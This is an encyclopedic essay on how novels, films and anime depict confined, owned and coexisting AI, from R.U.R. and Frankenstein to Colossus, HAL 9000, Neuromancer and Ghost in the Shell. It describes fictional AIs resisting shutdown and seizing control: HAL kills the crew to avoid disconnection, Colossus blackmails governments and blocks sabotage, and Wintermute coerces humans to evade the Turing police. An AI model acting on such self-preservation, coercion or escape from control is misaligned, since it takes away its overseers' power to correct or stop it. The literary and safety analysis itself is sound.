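# Confined, Bonded and Coexisting AI in Novels, Films and Anime

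## What these stories are about and where they come from

Fiction about artificial intelligence (AI) is about machines that do things that otherwise require a mind, such as planning, talking, learning or pursuing a goal. It is much older than the technology, and older than the term, which dates from 1955. In much of this fiction, people have locked the machine up, somebody owns it, or it lives among people as a neighbour.

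An AI is confined when walls, missing network links, law or a guard keep it from acting freely on the world. It is bonded when ownership, built-in obedience or attachment ties it to a person or a company. Coexistence means that people and AIs live together lastingly, on whatever terms. Built-in control means rules or devices inside the machine's mind that keep it from disobeying, whereas a wall or a guard works from outside. A human-like AI has a human appearance, voice or manner, regardless of what goes on inside it. A superintelligence outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and only some fictional machines are superintelligent. Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. AI risk is the possibility that AI systems cause serious harm, up to the loss of human control over them.

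Confinement, ownership and coexistence are situations an AI can be in rather than types of machine, and one story can include all three. In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a Czech play that appeared in English in 1923, a robot named Radius looks after the library in the factory manager's house. He lives with the family and belongs to the company. When he smashes the statues in the drawing room, the household ties him up until somebody can take him to the stamping mill, where the company grinds faulty robots to powder.

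### Servants, heads and a creature

The earliest artificial servants cause no trouble. In Homer's *Iliad*, from about the eighth century BCE, the disabled god Hephaestus makes golden handmaidens with understanding, speech and strength to help him in his forge. Talos, a bronze giant in the Greek epic *Argonautica*, patrols the shores of Crete and throws boulders at invaders. In *The automaton chronicles*, a short history of such figures, Cave and Dihal (2018) see both as expressing simple hopes for a servant who always obeys and a soldier who never tires.

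Medieval stories are darker. Scholars such as Roger Bacon and Albertus Magnus were said to have bronze heads that could answer any question, and in the tales the head is eventually destroyed, sometimes by people who mistrust it. In other tales, a helper does its job too well. The golem of Prague, a clay figure in Jewish legend, runs amok, and the broom in Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" keeps fetching water until the house floods. Aberystwyth University's account of the fear of technology points out that these creations have no will of their own and that humans do regain control of them.

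Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) offers no such rescue. Victor Frankenstein assembles a creature from human remains, brings it to life and abandons it. The creature learns to speak and read by secretly watching a family, meets with disgust wherever it shows itself, and kills its maker's brother, friend and bride. Unlike the broom, it has reasons, because it wants company and Frankenstein has destroyed the mate he was making for it, fearing that the two would breed. World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023) treats the creature as a case of machine learning, since everything it knows comes from people. The comparison is made in hindsight, and the creature is flesh rather than machinery, but it does show how much of the disaster follows from the way people treat the creature.

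*Frankenstein* has become a narrative template, a familiar plot that people use to imagine the future. In the usual short version, someone creates a thinking being, it turns on its maker, and the lesson is that the maker should not have created it. This version leaves out the maker's neglect of the being.

### R.U.R. and the Frankenstein complex

Čapek wrote *R.U.R.* in 1920, and it opened in Prague in 1921 and in New York in 1922. The play introduced the word "robot". The synopsis printed with the English version translates the word as "worker", while World Literature Today translates the related *robota* as something like "slave".

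A factory on a remote island makes Čapek's robots from a synthetic living substance, not metal, following a secret formula. Their designer, an engineer called young Rossum, went through human anatomy and left out whatever does not serve work, including happiness and the wish to play the piano. A robot costs 150 dollars, down from 10,000 fifteen years earlier, and replaces two and a half workmen. Domin, the general manager, expects that within ten years goods will cost practically nothing and nobody will have to work. When Alquist, the company's builder, objects that every worker in the world will be unemployed, Domin agrees and sees no harm in it.

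Ten years later the plan has gone badly wrong, and much of the damage happened without the robots disobeying anyone. American workers smashed robots, and people gave the robots firearms to use against the workers. Governments then bought robots as soldiers and fought more wars. People have stopped having children, and the scientists on the island cannot properly explain why. Universities petition for limits on production, but the company's shareholders refuse and the governments want larger armies. According to Dr. Gall, the head of the experimental department, nobody has the courage to demand a halt, because it is more convenient to let robots do the work.

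The robots also revolt. Helena, who came to the island to liberate them and stayed to marry Domin, wanted them to be more like people, so Gall secretly changed the formula to please her. He altered only a few hundred robots, but the leaders of the revolt come from that group. Radius, who has one of the improved brains, tells Helena that he wants no master and would like to be master over people.

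The robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he is a worker. This is a mistake, because the robots cannot reproduce and need people to make new ones. The best robots last only about twenty years, the formula is lost, and Alquist cannot reconstruct it. People, in turn, had come to depend on robots for labour and defence. The only way out comes in the epilogue, when two humanised robots fall in love. Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* records that when London critics focused on the robots, Čapek replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". The plot reflects this, since shareholders, ministries and customers make most of the fatal decisions.

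Later writers mainly copied the revolt. By the 1930s the robot that destroys its maker was so common in science fiction that the young Isaac Asimov found it boring, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry on *I, Robot*. He began to write about robots as engineered products with safeguards, the Three Laws of Robotics. He called the attitude he disliked the "Frankenstein complex", which he defined as "the unreasoning human fear of robots". The term first appears in his story "Little Lost Robot" of March 1947. The SF Encyclopedia's *Frankenstein Monster* explains the term as extending the fear of punishment for the impious creation of living beings to the creation of machines.

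The fear seems less unreasoning in his story. In the line where the term first occurs, which Wiktionary's entry *Frankenstein complex* quotes, the speaker admits that the complex "has a certain justification" and gives it as the reason for the First Law, the rule that protects humans from harm by robots. Such a rule makes sense only if robots could harm people without it.

### Four hopes and the fears that go with them

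Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal worked on these questions at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. In 2017 and 2018 the centre and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, ran a joint AI narratives project, which brought more than 150 people from research, government, industry and the arts to four workshops. The Royal Society's report on the project, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), found that well-known stories in the English-speaking West favour human-shaped machines and extreme outcomes, and come from a narrow range of authors. This is partly for practical reasons, since film needs something to show on screen and the cheapest way to show a thinking machine is to cast an actor. The report also names control as a core theme. An analysis of a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at one of the workshops,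 found that control, or the loss of it, kept coming up in films about AI.

Control is also central to the scheme in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019). The paper surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorts its findings into four hopes, each paired with a fear.

- Immortality and inhumanity. AI might help people to live much longer, and they might lose themselves on the way. The police officer Motoko Kusanagi in *Ghost in the Shell* has an artificial body that engineers can repair, and she wonders whether there is still a person in it.
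- Ease and obsolescence. Machines might take over the drudgery, and then nobody needs people. Domin's promise and what becomes of it in *R.U.R.* cover both halves.
- Gratification and alienation. A machine might meet every desire so well that people lose interest in one another. In E.T.A. Hoffmann's story "The Sandman" (1816) the student Nathanael forgets his fiancée for Olimpia, a perfect listener, and goes mad when he learns that she is an automaton.
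- Dominance and uprising. AI might give its owners power over others and then turn on the owners, as the defence network does in *The Terminator* (1984).

The hope and the fear in each pair start from the same situation and differ in who is in control. Machines do all the work in both halves of the ease pair, and a machine commands the weapons in both halves of the dominance pair. *Scary Robots*, a later article by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal on the same scheme, repeats the claim in its strongest form: "The conditions required to fulfil each hope also make a dystopian future possible." Cave and Dihal's history of automata suggests a reason. A perfect servant or soldier needs a mind of its own, preferably better than its owner's, but the owner still expects it to take orders. Cave and Dihal write that people want beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status".

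This works best for uprising, where the machine stops obeying. It fits the other pairs less neatly. Olimpia never disobeys anybody, and Čapek's robots make humanity superfluous largely by doing as they are told. People in those stories lose control in the sense that they can no longer manage without the machine, or no longer want to. Control in these stories therefore depends on whether the machine obeys and, separately, on whether its owners could still do without it.

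A survey like this is good evidence that certain hopes and fears recur across many works, and it gives readers a vocabulary for comparing them. But the result depends on which works the researchers gathered and how they sorted them, and other readers might have sorted them differently. The four pairs describe Western stories in English. The Royal Society notes that the usual picture of an intelligent machine in Britain is the Terminator, while in Japan it is Doraemon, a friendly blue robot cat. A survey of stories also can't show what audiences believe. That requires asking them, as Cave, Coughlan and Dihal did in a poll of the British public. It is even less able to show what real AI systems will do, and Cave and Dihal themselves warn that such imaginings may be quite detached from the technology.

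### Seven cases

The seven cases below cover fourteen works or series. Each was chosen because it shows a different way of holding a machine or living with it.

| Works | What holds the machine, or joins it to people |
|---|---|
| *Colossus* (D. F. Jones, novel, 1966) and HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (film, 1968) | Trust: people hand a computer the missiles or the spaceship |
| *Neuromancer* (William Gibson, novel, 1984) and *Ghost in the Shell* (anime film, 1995) | Law and the authorities that enforce it |
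| *Ex Machina* (film, 2014) | A locked room and a visitor who comes to test the prisoner |
| *Beatless* (Satoshi Hase, novel, 2012; anime, 2018) | Sealed sites for superintelligences, and a legal owner for a single robot |
| Asimov's robot stories (from 1940), *Time of Eve* (anime, from 2008) and *The Murderbot Diaries* (Martha Wells, from 2017) | Built-in control |
| *Her* (film, 2013), *Klara and the Sun* (Kazuo Ishiguro, novel, 2021) and *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (Ted Chiang, novella, 2010) | Purchase, and the attachment that grows out of it |
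| "With Folded Hands" (Jack Williamson, story, 1947) and the Culture novels (Iain M. Banks, from 1987) | Very little: the machines look after the people |

These works are not a representative sample of fiction about AI. All of them are in English or Japanese, most are well known, and they were chosen for variety. The proportion of machines in the table that get free therefore doesn't show how often fictional machines do, let alone real ones.

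Another reason for caution in every case is that stories need conflict. The Royal Society's report observes that a perfect world in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull story, so an author who builds a prison or a set of rules for a machine will nearly always put it under strain. Dihal makes the same point about the Three Laws in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*: "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!" The failure of a safeguard in a novel can show how such a safeguard might fail, but not how likely it is to fail, because the plot required a failure.

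## Colossus and HAL 9000: computers trusted with control

The first case covers two computers that do not start out as prisoners. People put Colossus in charge of nuclear missiles and HAL 9000 in charge of a spaceship, expecting them to do the job better than a person could, and both go on to kill people. D. F. Jones, a British novelist who had been a Royal Navy commander, published *Colossus* in 1966. Joseph Sargent's film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, opened in New York in 1970. HAL 9000 appears in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Kubrick wrote with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke.

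### A computer sealed against people

The scientist Charles Forbin designed Colossus, a computer inside the Rocky Mountains that controls the American nuclear arsenal. In the film, it has its own reactor, is surrounded by radiation that keeps everybody out, and monitors radio, television and data traffic around the world through more than 100,000 sensors and communication devices. Nobody can switch it off. Kirkus Reviews (1967), reviewing the novel, quoted the boast that "no human being can touch Colossus".

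The government in the novel does this because it expects an unemotional, logical and impregnable computer to make the world safer than politicians can, and the President is glad to be rid of the burden. Nuclear deterrence also works only if the enemy believes the missiles will be launched, and a threat that nobody can call off is easier to believe. Kubrick's earlier film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) has a Soviet doomsday machine that nobody can disarm, for much the same reason. Forbin has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but he completes the project.

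The wall around Colossus keeps people away from the AI, whereas such walls usually keep an AI away from the world. Its designers wanted to stop Soviet saboteurs, and the wall never fails. But it also keeps Forbin out when he has a good reason to get in, so the safety feature makes the machine impossible to stop.

Two critics find this implausible. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, a long design critique of the film, accepts nearly everything in the plot except that engineers would make it impossible to unplug the machine. *Colossus*, an essay on the University of Southern California's Scalar site, calls the film's critique of technology obvious and implausible, and the President "bizarrely complacent". The design is reckless as engineering, but Jones was taking one side of a real trade-off to its extreme. Sci-fi Interfaces partly concedes the drawback of an off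 switch: if human judgement led to the Cold War, a machine under human control may not be able to end it. If the President could switch Colossus off, the deterrent would again depend on the President's steadiness.

### The link and the missiles

Colossus begins by reporting that another system exists. The Soviet Union then announces that it has a missile computer too, called Guardian, and Colossus asks for a connection to it. Both governments agree. In the film, the President hopes to learn what the Soviet machine can do, and in the novel, Forbin thinks the request fits the computer's defence mission.

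The two computers begin with multiplication tables and get to calculus in less than an hour. Within hours the printouts contain physics new to the scientists, and soon the machines are using a language no human can read. The leaders on both sides fear for their military secrets and cut the line.

Colossus and Guardian both demand that the link between them be restored. When the leaders refuse, each computer launches a missile at the other's country. In the film, the governments hurriedly restore the link, and Colossus intercepts the missile heading for Texas. The Soviets say they tried to reconnect Guardian but could not do it in time, and the American missile destroys a Siberian oil complex and a nearby town. The public doesn't find out. Washington announces that a missile went off course during a test and destroyed itself, and Moscow blames a meteorite.

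Forbin takes the computers' new physics as a sign of enormous intelligence, but the blackmail doesn't require much intelligence. In the humorous series *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), the AI researcher David Pynadath points out that Colossus could have got the same results with a single rule: "If X does not give me Y, then nuke X." On this reading, Colossus's power comes more from its arsenal than from its intelligence. Sci-fi Interfaces adds that the film hardly demonstrates the machine's intelligence, and that the audience mostly has to take Forbin's word for it.

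### The attempts to disarm it

Colossus still needs people. At first it can launch missiles but not aim them, and it has no hands, so technicians must service the warheads, install its cameras and build it a loudspeaker. This dependence gives Forbin his only chance to resist.

Forbin begins by meeting Guardian's designer, Kuprin, in secret. The computers find out, order Forbin home and threaten to fire a missile at Moscow unless Soviet agents kill Kuprin. The agents kill him. Colossus then has Forbin watched around the clock. To get messages out, Forbin tells the computer that his colleague Cleo Markham is his mistress and that he needs to be alone with her at night. Colossus asks how many nights a week he needs, rather than wants, and they agree on four.

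The conspirators in the film try to overload Colossus with a doctored test program, but the computer detects it and orders the execution of the programmers responsible. They also plan to replace the warheads' triggers with dummies during routine maintenance, which will take three years. When Colossus orders both governments to aim their missiles at the countries it does not yet control, the crews have an excuse to work on all the missiles at once, and the conspirators celebrate. But Colossus has been watching the sabotage all along, and during a worldwide broadcast it sets off two of the missiles in their silos, killing thousands.

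The book and the film tell nearly the same story, with some differences in detail.

| | Novel (1966) | Film (1970) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | The 1990s, in a "United States of North America" | The Cold War United States |
| After the link is cut | The computers destroy both missiles once they have the link back, but the explosions kill thousands | Colossus stops one missile, and the other destroys a Siberian town |
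| Punishment for the sabotage | A warhead explodes in its American silo, and a Soviet missile hits Los Angeles | Two missiles explode in their silos, one in each country |
| Site of the next, larger computer | The Isle of Wight | Crete, which 500,000 people have to leave |
| Forbin's last word | "Never!", and then an ambiguous "Never?" | "Never!" |

### Peace on the computer's terms

After merging with Guardian, Colossus makes a broadcast in which it calls itself the voice of World Control. It offers people a choice between peace with plenty and death, and promises to end famine, overpopulation and disease. TCM's *The Forbin Project* prints the speech, which includes the line "We can coexist, but only on my terms." Colossus also predicts that people will come to defend it out of self-interest. When it tells Forbin that in time they will love it, he answers, "Never!"

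Sci-fi Interfaces' *Report Card* (2019) criticizes the film for presenting the computer as just another brutal dictator and never admitting that its plan is working. The reviewer reckons that millions may have died, but that there will be no more wars and no nuclear annihilation. The site's longer critique argues that war has killed somewhere between 150 million and a billion people throughout history, so a machine that only counts lives would accept a million deaths to end it. It adds that people also accept force for someone's own good in some situations, as when an adult snatches a toddler back from a busy road.

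The best reply comes from the same critique: the killing wasn't necessary, because people in the real world backed away from nuclear war without a dictator, through diplomacy, public pressure and some luck. Colossus also never explains its forecasts or shows anybody the alternatives, and even someone who drags a toddler off a road owes the child at least that. The bargain looks good only to somebody who already trusts the machine's forecasts, and the film gives little reason to trust them. Williamson's "With Folded Hands" and the Culture novels address whether people could live well under a machine that did deserve such trust.

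Critics have disagreed about how brave the film is. According to Pynadath, Universal at first held it back because it was so grim, but Tom Milne of *Time Out*, quoted on Rotten Tomatoes, thought the script turns "craven" after an excellent beginning. The Scalar essay criticizes the film for letting the scientists, especially Forbin, escape punishment and blame. Forbin does blame himself, as RetroZap's *Colossus* notes, but nobody in the story holds him or the President to account, and by the end no institution remains that could.

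Jones wrote two sequels, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974) and *Colossus and the Crab* (1977). In them, Colossus stops working after years in charge of the world's defence. This suits the Martians, who want half of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Removing it would kill almost one person in four.

### HAL 9000 on the screen

HAL runs the spaceship *Discovery One* on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts, David Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three more are in hibernation. HAL talks with the crew, plays chess with Poole and operates everything from the doors to the life support. HAL says that no computer of its type has ever made a mistake.

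Then HAL reports that a part in the ship's antenna is about to fail. Bowman brings it in and finds nothing wrong, and an identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL is wrong. HAL attributes the discrepancy to human error. The two astronauts shut themselves in a space pod, where they think HAL can't hear them, and agree to disconnect HAL if the part turns out to be sound. Bowman is uneasy, because as far as he knows nobody has ever disconnected a computer of this type. HAL reads their lips through the pod's window.

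HAL kills Poole while he is working outside the ship, turns off the life support of the three sleeping crew members, and refuses to let Bowman back in from his pod, saying that the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock, enters the room that houses HAL's memory and pulls out the modules one by one, while HAL pleads with him, sings a song and falls silent. Until then, HAL was the only one awake on board who knew the purpose of the voyage. A recorded message now tells Bowman that scientists have found evidence of extraterrestrial intelligence and that the ship is following it to Jupiter.

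The film doesn't explain why HAL went wrong. Viewers can blame a simple malfunction, fear of disconnection or the secret it was keeping. The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence talks (and talks)*, written for the film's fiftieth anniversary in 2018, suggests that HAL kills because it tells itself a "bad story" in which the crew could compromise the mission. This fits the events rather well, since HAL mistakes the astronauts' threat to it for a threat to the mission, but Bowman then reaches Jupiter without its help.

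### The explanation in Clarke's novels

Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, written alongside the film and published a few months after the premiere, explains HAL's behavior. HAL's makers designed it to process information accurately and conceal nothing, but mission planners then ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole, the people it works with every day. The strain shows first in its dealings with Earth, because controllers there monitor its performance by radio, and the false alarm concerns the antenna that carries this radio link. When the astronauts talk about disconnecting HAL, it takes this as a threat to its existence, because it has never been unconscious and doesn't know that it could wake up again.

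In the sequel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), Dr. Chandra, the scientist who taught HAL, makes the same diagnosis and blames the officials who gave it contradictory instructions. In the 1984 film adaptation, another crew needs HAL's help to escape Jupiter, although HAL will not survive. Chandra finally tells HAL the truth, and it cooperates.

Clarke co-wrote the screenplay, so his explanation that conflicting orders caused HAL's error carries more weight than a critic's guess. But the explanation comes from his novels, and anyone who cites *2001* as a story about conflicting orders is relying on them. Kubrick's film shows that HAL keeps a secret and makes an error, but it never states that the secret caused the error.

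### Why Bowman can switch HAL off

Pynadath attributes the difference between the two computers to their funders. A space programme paid for HAL, and its makers included a way for an astronaut to deactivate its higher functions. Colossus was funded by the military, which worried mainly about interference by other people, so its makers deliberately omitted such a mechanism. Pynadath jokingly advises aspiring designers of evil AI to look for funders who are "more paranoid about other people than about the technology itself".

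In the film *2001*, HAL's fail-safe is less reassuring than this suggests. It works only after four people have died, and only because of several fortunate circumstances. Bowman can open the emergency airlock without HAL's consent and enter the room that holds the memory modules. The ship's automatic systems keep running without HAL's higher functions, so disconnecting HAL doesn't kill Bowman. HAL also has no hostages left to threaten.

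Forbin has none of these advantages. He can't reach Colossus, and even if he could cut its power, he would have to do it before it launched a missile. So he tries to disable the warheads instead. A shutdown button alone would not have saved him if Colossus could see him walking towards it.

### Hostility or obedience

SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes a computer that develops ambitions of its own and ignores all commands, and contrasts it with "the neurotic HAL". More recent commentators tend to describe the opposite. The Next Reel's *Colossus*, an episode page of a film podcast, describes the machine as frightening because it does not malfunction and does exactly what people asked of it. RetroZap quotes Colossus making the same claim in the film: "The object in constructing me was to prevent war. This object is attained."

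Much of the plot follows from that objective and doesn't require the computer to hate anybody. A computer that has to prevent war can't do so if someone disarms or dismantles it, so it will guard its missiles and watch its makers. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources, improving one's own abilities and staying switched on. Sci-fi Interfaces finds several of these steps in the film, where Colossus improves its reasoning and hardware, seeks control of weapons and uses murder to control people. It also notes that Forbin's team had done nothing to guard against them.

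A change in the order weakens the claim that Colossus only follows it. The government built the computer to defend the West against its enemies, but by the end it is preventing war of any kind, and it blows up a missile on American soil to do so. Either Colossus replaced its task with a broader one between the President's announcement and the broadcast, or its makers gave it two tasks without noticing. It also plans to abolish disease and expand into new machines devoted to knowledge, and it wants to be loved. In the novel, its partner Guardian orders Soviet agents to execute Guardian's own designer for "anti-machine activities", which sounds more like partisanship than arms control. A literal reading of the order explains why Colossus will not let itself be stopped, but explains less well what it wants to do afterwards.

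If one accepts Clarke's account, HAL's actions require even less hostility than those of Colossus. People gave HAL two conflicting instructions and then proposed to disconnect it. With the crew dead, there would be nobody left to deceive and the mission could continue. The solution is monstrous, but the planners created every element of the problem. Both stories therefore need a machine that has a goal, can see that people are about to get in its way, and has the means to prevent them, but the machine doesn't have to be wicked.

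### Control given away in advance

In *Colossus* these means pass to the computer at the beginning. Kirkus Reviews quotes the President's announcement that since eight o'clock that morning the country's defence "has been the responsibility of a machine". The computer has not yet disobeyed anyone, but everything already depends on what it will do. The characters realise what they have given up only later, when they first give it an order it doesn't accept, to do without the link, and find that they cannot enforce it.

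Whether delegation is a mistake depends partly on whether it can be reversed. The crew of *Discovery One* rely on HAL for the air they breathe, which is at least as much as the President hands to Colossus. Bowman still regains control of the ship because the arrangement is reversible, though barely. *WarGames* (1983), another film about a computer with access to the missiles, is also about whether people can take back control. Its effect on an American president is discussed later, with the other consequences of such stories.

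Fierce Network's *Where is your AI off switch now?*, a recent opinion piece in the telecommunications trade press, applies *Colossus* to present-day AI. It argues that the real risk is "building infrastructure we can't afford to turn off", in systems too large for anyone to understand or audit fully. Forbin wants to turn Colossus off but can't get at it, whereas the owners of such infrastructure would choose to leave it running because too much else would stop working. The film ends before this could happen, so it provides no evidence for the prediction, but Colossus makes a similar one when it tells people that they will defend it out of self-interest. If they did, it would no longer need the mountain and the radiation to protect it.

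## Neuromancer and Ghost in the Shell: AIs held by law that seek to merge

Unlike the governments in *Colossus*, the authorities in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) limit how intelligent AIs can become and police them, so the AI has to get around both restrictions. In Mamoru Oshii's animated film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), based on a manga by Masamune Shirow, a program is on the run from the government department that made it. Both AIs free themselves by merging with another mind. The AI in *Neuromancer* hires criminals to bring the merger about. The program in *Ghost in the Shell* asks for political asylum before it merges.

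### The law on AIs in Neuromancer

Gibson's hackers plug their brains into cyberspace, also called the matrix, a worldwide data network that they see as a landscape of glowing shapes. AIs are rare there, and most of the smart ones are military. Wintermute, the AI behind the plot, belongs to Tessier-Ashpool, a secretive family company based in Freeside, an orbital resort. Five things confine Wintermute.

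- Registration. AIs have numbers in the Turing Registry, whose name recalls the mathematician Alan Turing.
- A police force. The Turing police watch the AIs and can arrest people who help one to escape its limits.
- A ceiling on intelligence. An AI may be only as clever as the Turing police allow, and they will wipe any AI that starts working out how to make itself smarter. As one character puts it, "Every AI ever built has an electro-magnetic shotgun wired to its forehead."
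- Ownership. Wintermute has limited Swiss citizenship, but Tessier-Ashpool owns its original software and the mainframe in Berne that it runs on.
- A divided mind. Wintermute is one part of a possible larger mind, and a second AI in Rio de Janeiro is another. Wintermute compares talking to it with talking to a small piece of a man's left brain after surgeons have severed the lobes.

The line about the shotgun comes from the Flatline, a recording of a dead hacker named McCoy Pauley. He mocks the citizenship: "I own your brain and what you know, but your thoughts have Swiss citizenship." He also knows how well companies defend such machines, because he tried to break into the AI in Rio when he was alive. Its defensive software, known as ice, left him brain-dead until an assistant pulled off his electrodes. Like the radiation around Colossus, the ice keeps people away from the AI.

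The novelist Rudy Rucker wrote in his notes on the book that the shotgun line was interesting to reread in 2023, when many people were worried about increasingly capable AI. Gibson's imagined rule leaves a clever AI alone but punishes one that tries to become cleverer, so it works only if the police notice the attempt in time.

### Wintermute's recruits

Wintermute wants to unite with the AI in Rio. It can make phone calls, move money and forge records, but it can't burgle a house or free itself from its hardware. So it spends years assembling a crew, most of whom don't know at first who they are working for. The table lists them in roughly the order they join.

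| Recruit | What the plan needs from them | What Wintermute offers or threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Willis Corto, a colonel who lost his sanity after a disastrous wartime raid | A human being to give orders and pay bills | A new personality called Armitage |
| Molly, a fighter with blades under her fingernails | Break-ins | Money |
| Case, a hacker whose former employers crippled his nervous system for stealing from them | A way through the software defences | A cure, and then sacs of the same poison in his blood vessels |
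| The Flatline, whom Molly and Case steal from a company archive | Experience with AIs | Nothing, but he asks Case to erase him afterwards |
| Peter Riviera, a performer who projects illusions | An invitation into the family's home, Villa Straylight | Kidnapping, and a steady supply of drugs |
| The Founders of Zion, an orbiting Rastafarian colony | A space tug and its pilot | Music, and a part in a prophecy |

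Wintermute tailors its hold to each person. Corto was a catatonic patient in a French institution, where an experimental programme gave patients microcomputers to work with. Wintermute reached him through his computer and built the Armitage personality on his obsession with the officers who had betrayed his unit. Case wants his old life back, so Armitage has a clinic repair his nerves. The poison sacs then dissolve slowly and will cripple him again unless he finishes the job in time.

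The people on this list all help, though they aren't entirely fooled. Molly pays a gang to find out who is behind Armitage, and the gang names Wintermute. The Founders of Zion believe the voice on their radio may belong to a false prophet, and they send a second pilot to watch the first.

Wintermute also manages their feelings. It speaks to Case through copies of people he knows, which it builds from his memories. In a passage reprinted in LitCharts' *ICE Quotes in Neuromancer*, it shows him a wasps' nest from one of his nightmares and compares it to what the Tessier-Ashpool family would like to be. Wintermute has noticed that Case is starting to hate it and approves, but tells him to "hate them instead". Case later needs that hatred to fly well enough to get through the last defences.

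Case receives a Chinese military virus for the attack from a firm in Frankfurt. He uses his computer to trace the firm's ownership through several owners to Tessier-Ashpool, which means the family's own company has supplied the weapon for use against its AI. The Flatline remarks that he couldn't tell a move by the parent company from one the AI makes on its own, and the police would have the same difficulty. The ban on independent AIs also makes one harder to suspect. When Case first hears that an AI is paying Armitage, he assumes that the company must be behind it because AIs aren't allowed any autonomy.

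### The word that Wintermute cannot know

Three Turing police agents arrest Case in Freeside for conspiring to make an AI more powerful, and one of them accuses him of having no care for his own species. Wintermute kills all three with machines it controls, including a gardening robot. Other parts of its plan are failing. Armitage's original personality, Corto, resurfaces, as Wintermute had warned Case it would, and Wintermute ejects him into space. Riviera, whose file describes him as a compulsive traitor, gets into the villa and changes sides. Molly follows him in and is captured.

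For the merger to take place, Case has to cut through the ice with the virus while somebody in the villa speaks a password to a jewelled mechanical head, which is a computer terminal. Wintermute can't say the password because its makers built it so that it can't know the word, even if someone tells it. This is the one limit in the novel that works as intended, and Wintermute can get past it only through a person who knows the word and is willing to say it.

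That person is 3Jane, a daughter of the family. Her mother, Marie-France, commissioned the two AIs and wanted the family to live in partnership with them, leaving its business decisions to machines. Marie-France's husband rejected the idea and killed her. Case comes to believe that she built the urge to unite into Wintermute. If he is right, one of the AIs' owners began the escape, and Wintermute is still carrying out her project long after her death.

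The AI in Rio, which calls itself Neuromancer, doesn't want to merge. It traps Case on a simulated beach with a copy of his dead girlfriend, Linda Lee, and invites him to stay. He refuses, goes to the villa with the tug's pilot, and tells 3Jane that nothing in her life will change unless she gives up the word. She does, and the two AIs become one.

The crew get their money, and Case is rid of the poison in his body. The new mind later appears on a screen in his hotel room and tells him it is now the whole matrix. Case asks how the world has changed, and it answers that things are much as they were. It has found signs of another mind like itself in old radio signals from the Centauri system, and now talks to its own kind. In the sequel, *Count Zero* (1986), the merged mind has broken up, and hackers deal with the pieces as if they were voodoo gods.

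The legal scheme takes up only a few lines of dialogue, but it shapes the plot, because nearly every step of the burglary responds to one of its restrictions. Paul Brians's university study guide, *Study Materials* (2016), puts less weight on the plot. It says that it matters little if Gibson's plots and characters are "shallow and trite", because the way he tells the story is what stands out.

Apple TV has adapted the novel into a ten-episode series. Engadget's *Here's our first look at Apple TV's Neuromancer adaptation* (2026) gives its release date as 22 January 2027.

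### A program caught in a body

*Ghost in the Shell* takes place in 2029. Many people have electronic brain casings that connect them to the networks, and some, like the police officer Motoko Kusanagi, have almost no natural body left. In the film, a "ghost" is the consciousness inside a body, and the "shell" is the body itself, according to the introduction to the film's transcript in Scraps from the Loft's *Ghost in the Shell (1995)*. Kusanagi works for Section 9, a security unit looking for a hacker known as the Puppet Master.

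The Puppet Master hacks into people's minds. One victim, a garbage collector, is helping with an attack on a government interpreter but believes he is spying on his wife during a divorce. The wife and daughter he talks about do not exist. The Puppet Master gave him the memories of them, and the police have no reliable way to remove them.

The police then find a female robot body with no human brain in it. According to Sci-fi Interfaces' *Ghost in the Shell* (2013), somebody hacked a factory to make the body, a consciousness downloaded into it, and it escaped, but a truck ran it over. Officials from another security department, Section 6, arrive to collect it. Their chief, Nakamura, claims that his people lured the Puppet Master's ghost into the body from an original body elsewhere.

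The Puppet Master has no other body, because Section 6 itself created it as an espionage program code-named Project 2501. SlashFilm's *Ghost In The Shell Ending Explained* notes that the program's attacks on people's minds break the rules on electronic brains but follow its original programming. The Puppet Master later tells Kusanagi that it became self-aware while moving through the networks, and that its programmers considered this a fault and put it in a body to cut off its network access. The keepers in *Beatless* also hold their superintelligences by isolating them from networks.

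### The request for asylum

The damaged body speaks while the officials are discussing it. When Section 9's chief asks whether it is an artificial intelligence, it replies, "Incorrect. I am not AI" (quoted on IMDb). It calls itself a living, thinking entity that came into being in the "sea of information", and asks Section 9 for political asylum.

Nakamura calls this ridiculous and says the program is only preserving itself, as its makers designed it to do. According to the Ghost in the Shell Wiki's summary, the program replies that human DNA is also a set of programs for preserving itself and passes a kind of memory from one generation to the next. It says that memory makes people individuals, and that the huge growth of stored data has produced another form of consciousness. It adds that Nakamura couldn't prove his own existence as a thinking being either.

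This is a good reply to Nakamura, whose objection would also count against people, but it doesn't show that the program is conscious. A computer virus preserves and copies itself, and nobody thinks it deserves asylum. *Ghost in the Shell (1995): Who is the "Other"?*, a post for a Vanderbilt University course, points out that the speech treats human and machine thought as two separate forms while making memory and thought essential to existence. The Puppet Master also says that nobody can define memory, which makes it equally hard to rule the program in or out.

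The Puppet Master's request for asylum is legally odd because people normally seek asylum in another country, and Section 9 and Section 6 belong to the same government. The Puppet Master is also wanted for serious crimes. When an official objects that the country doesn't set criminals free, the Puppet Master remarks that at least it has no death penalty.

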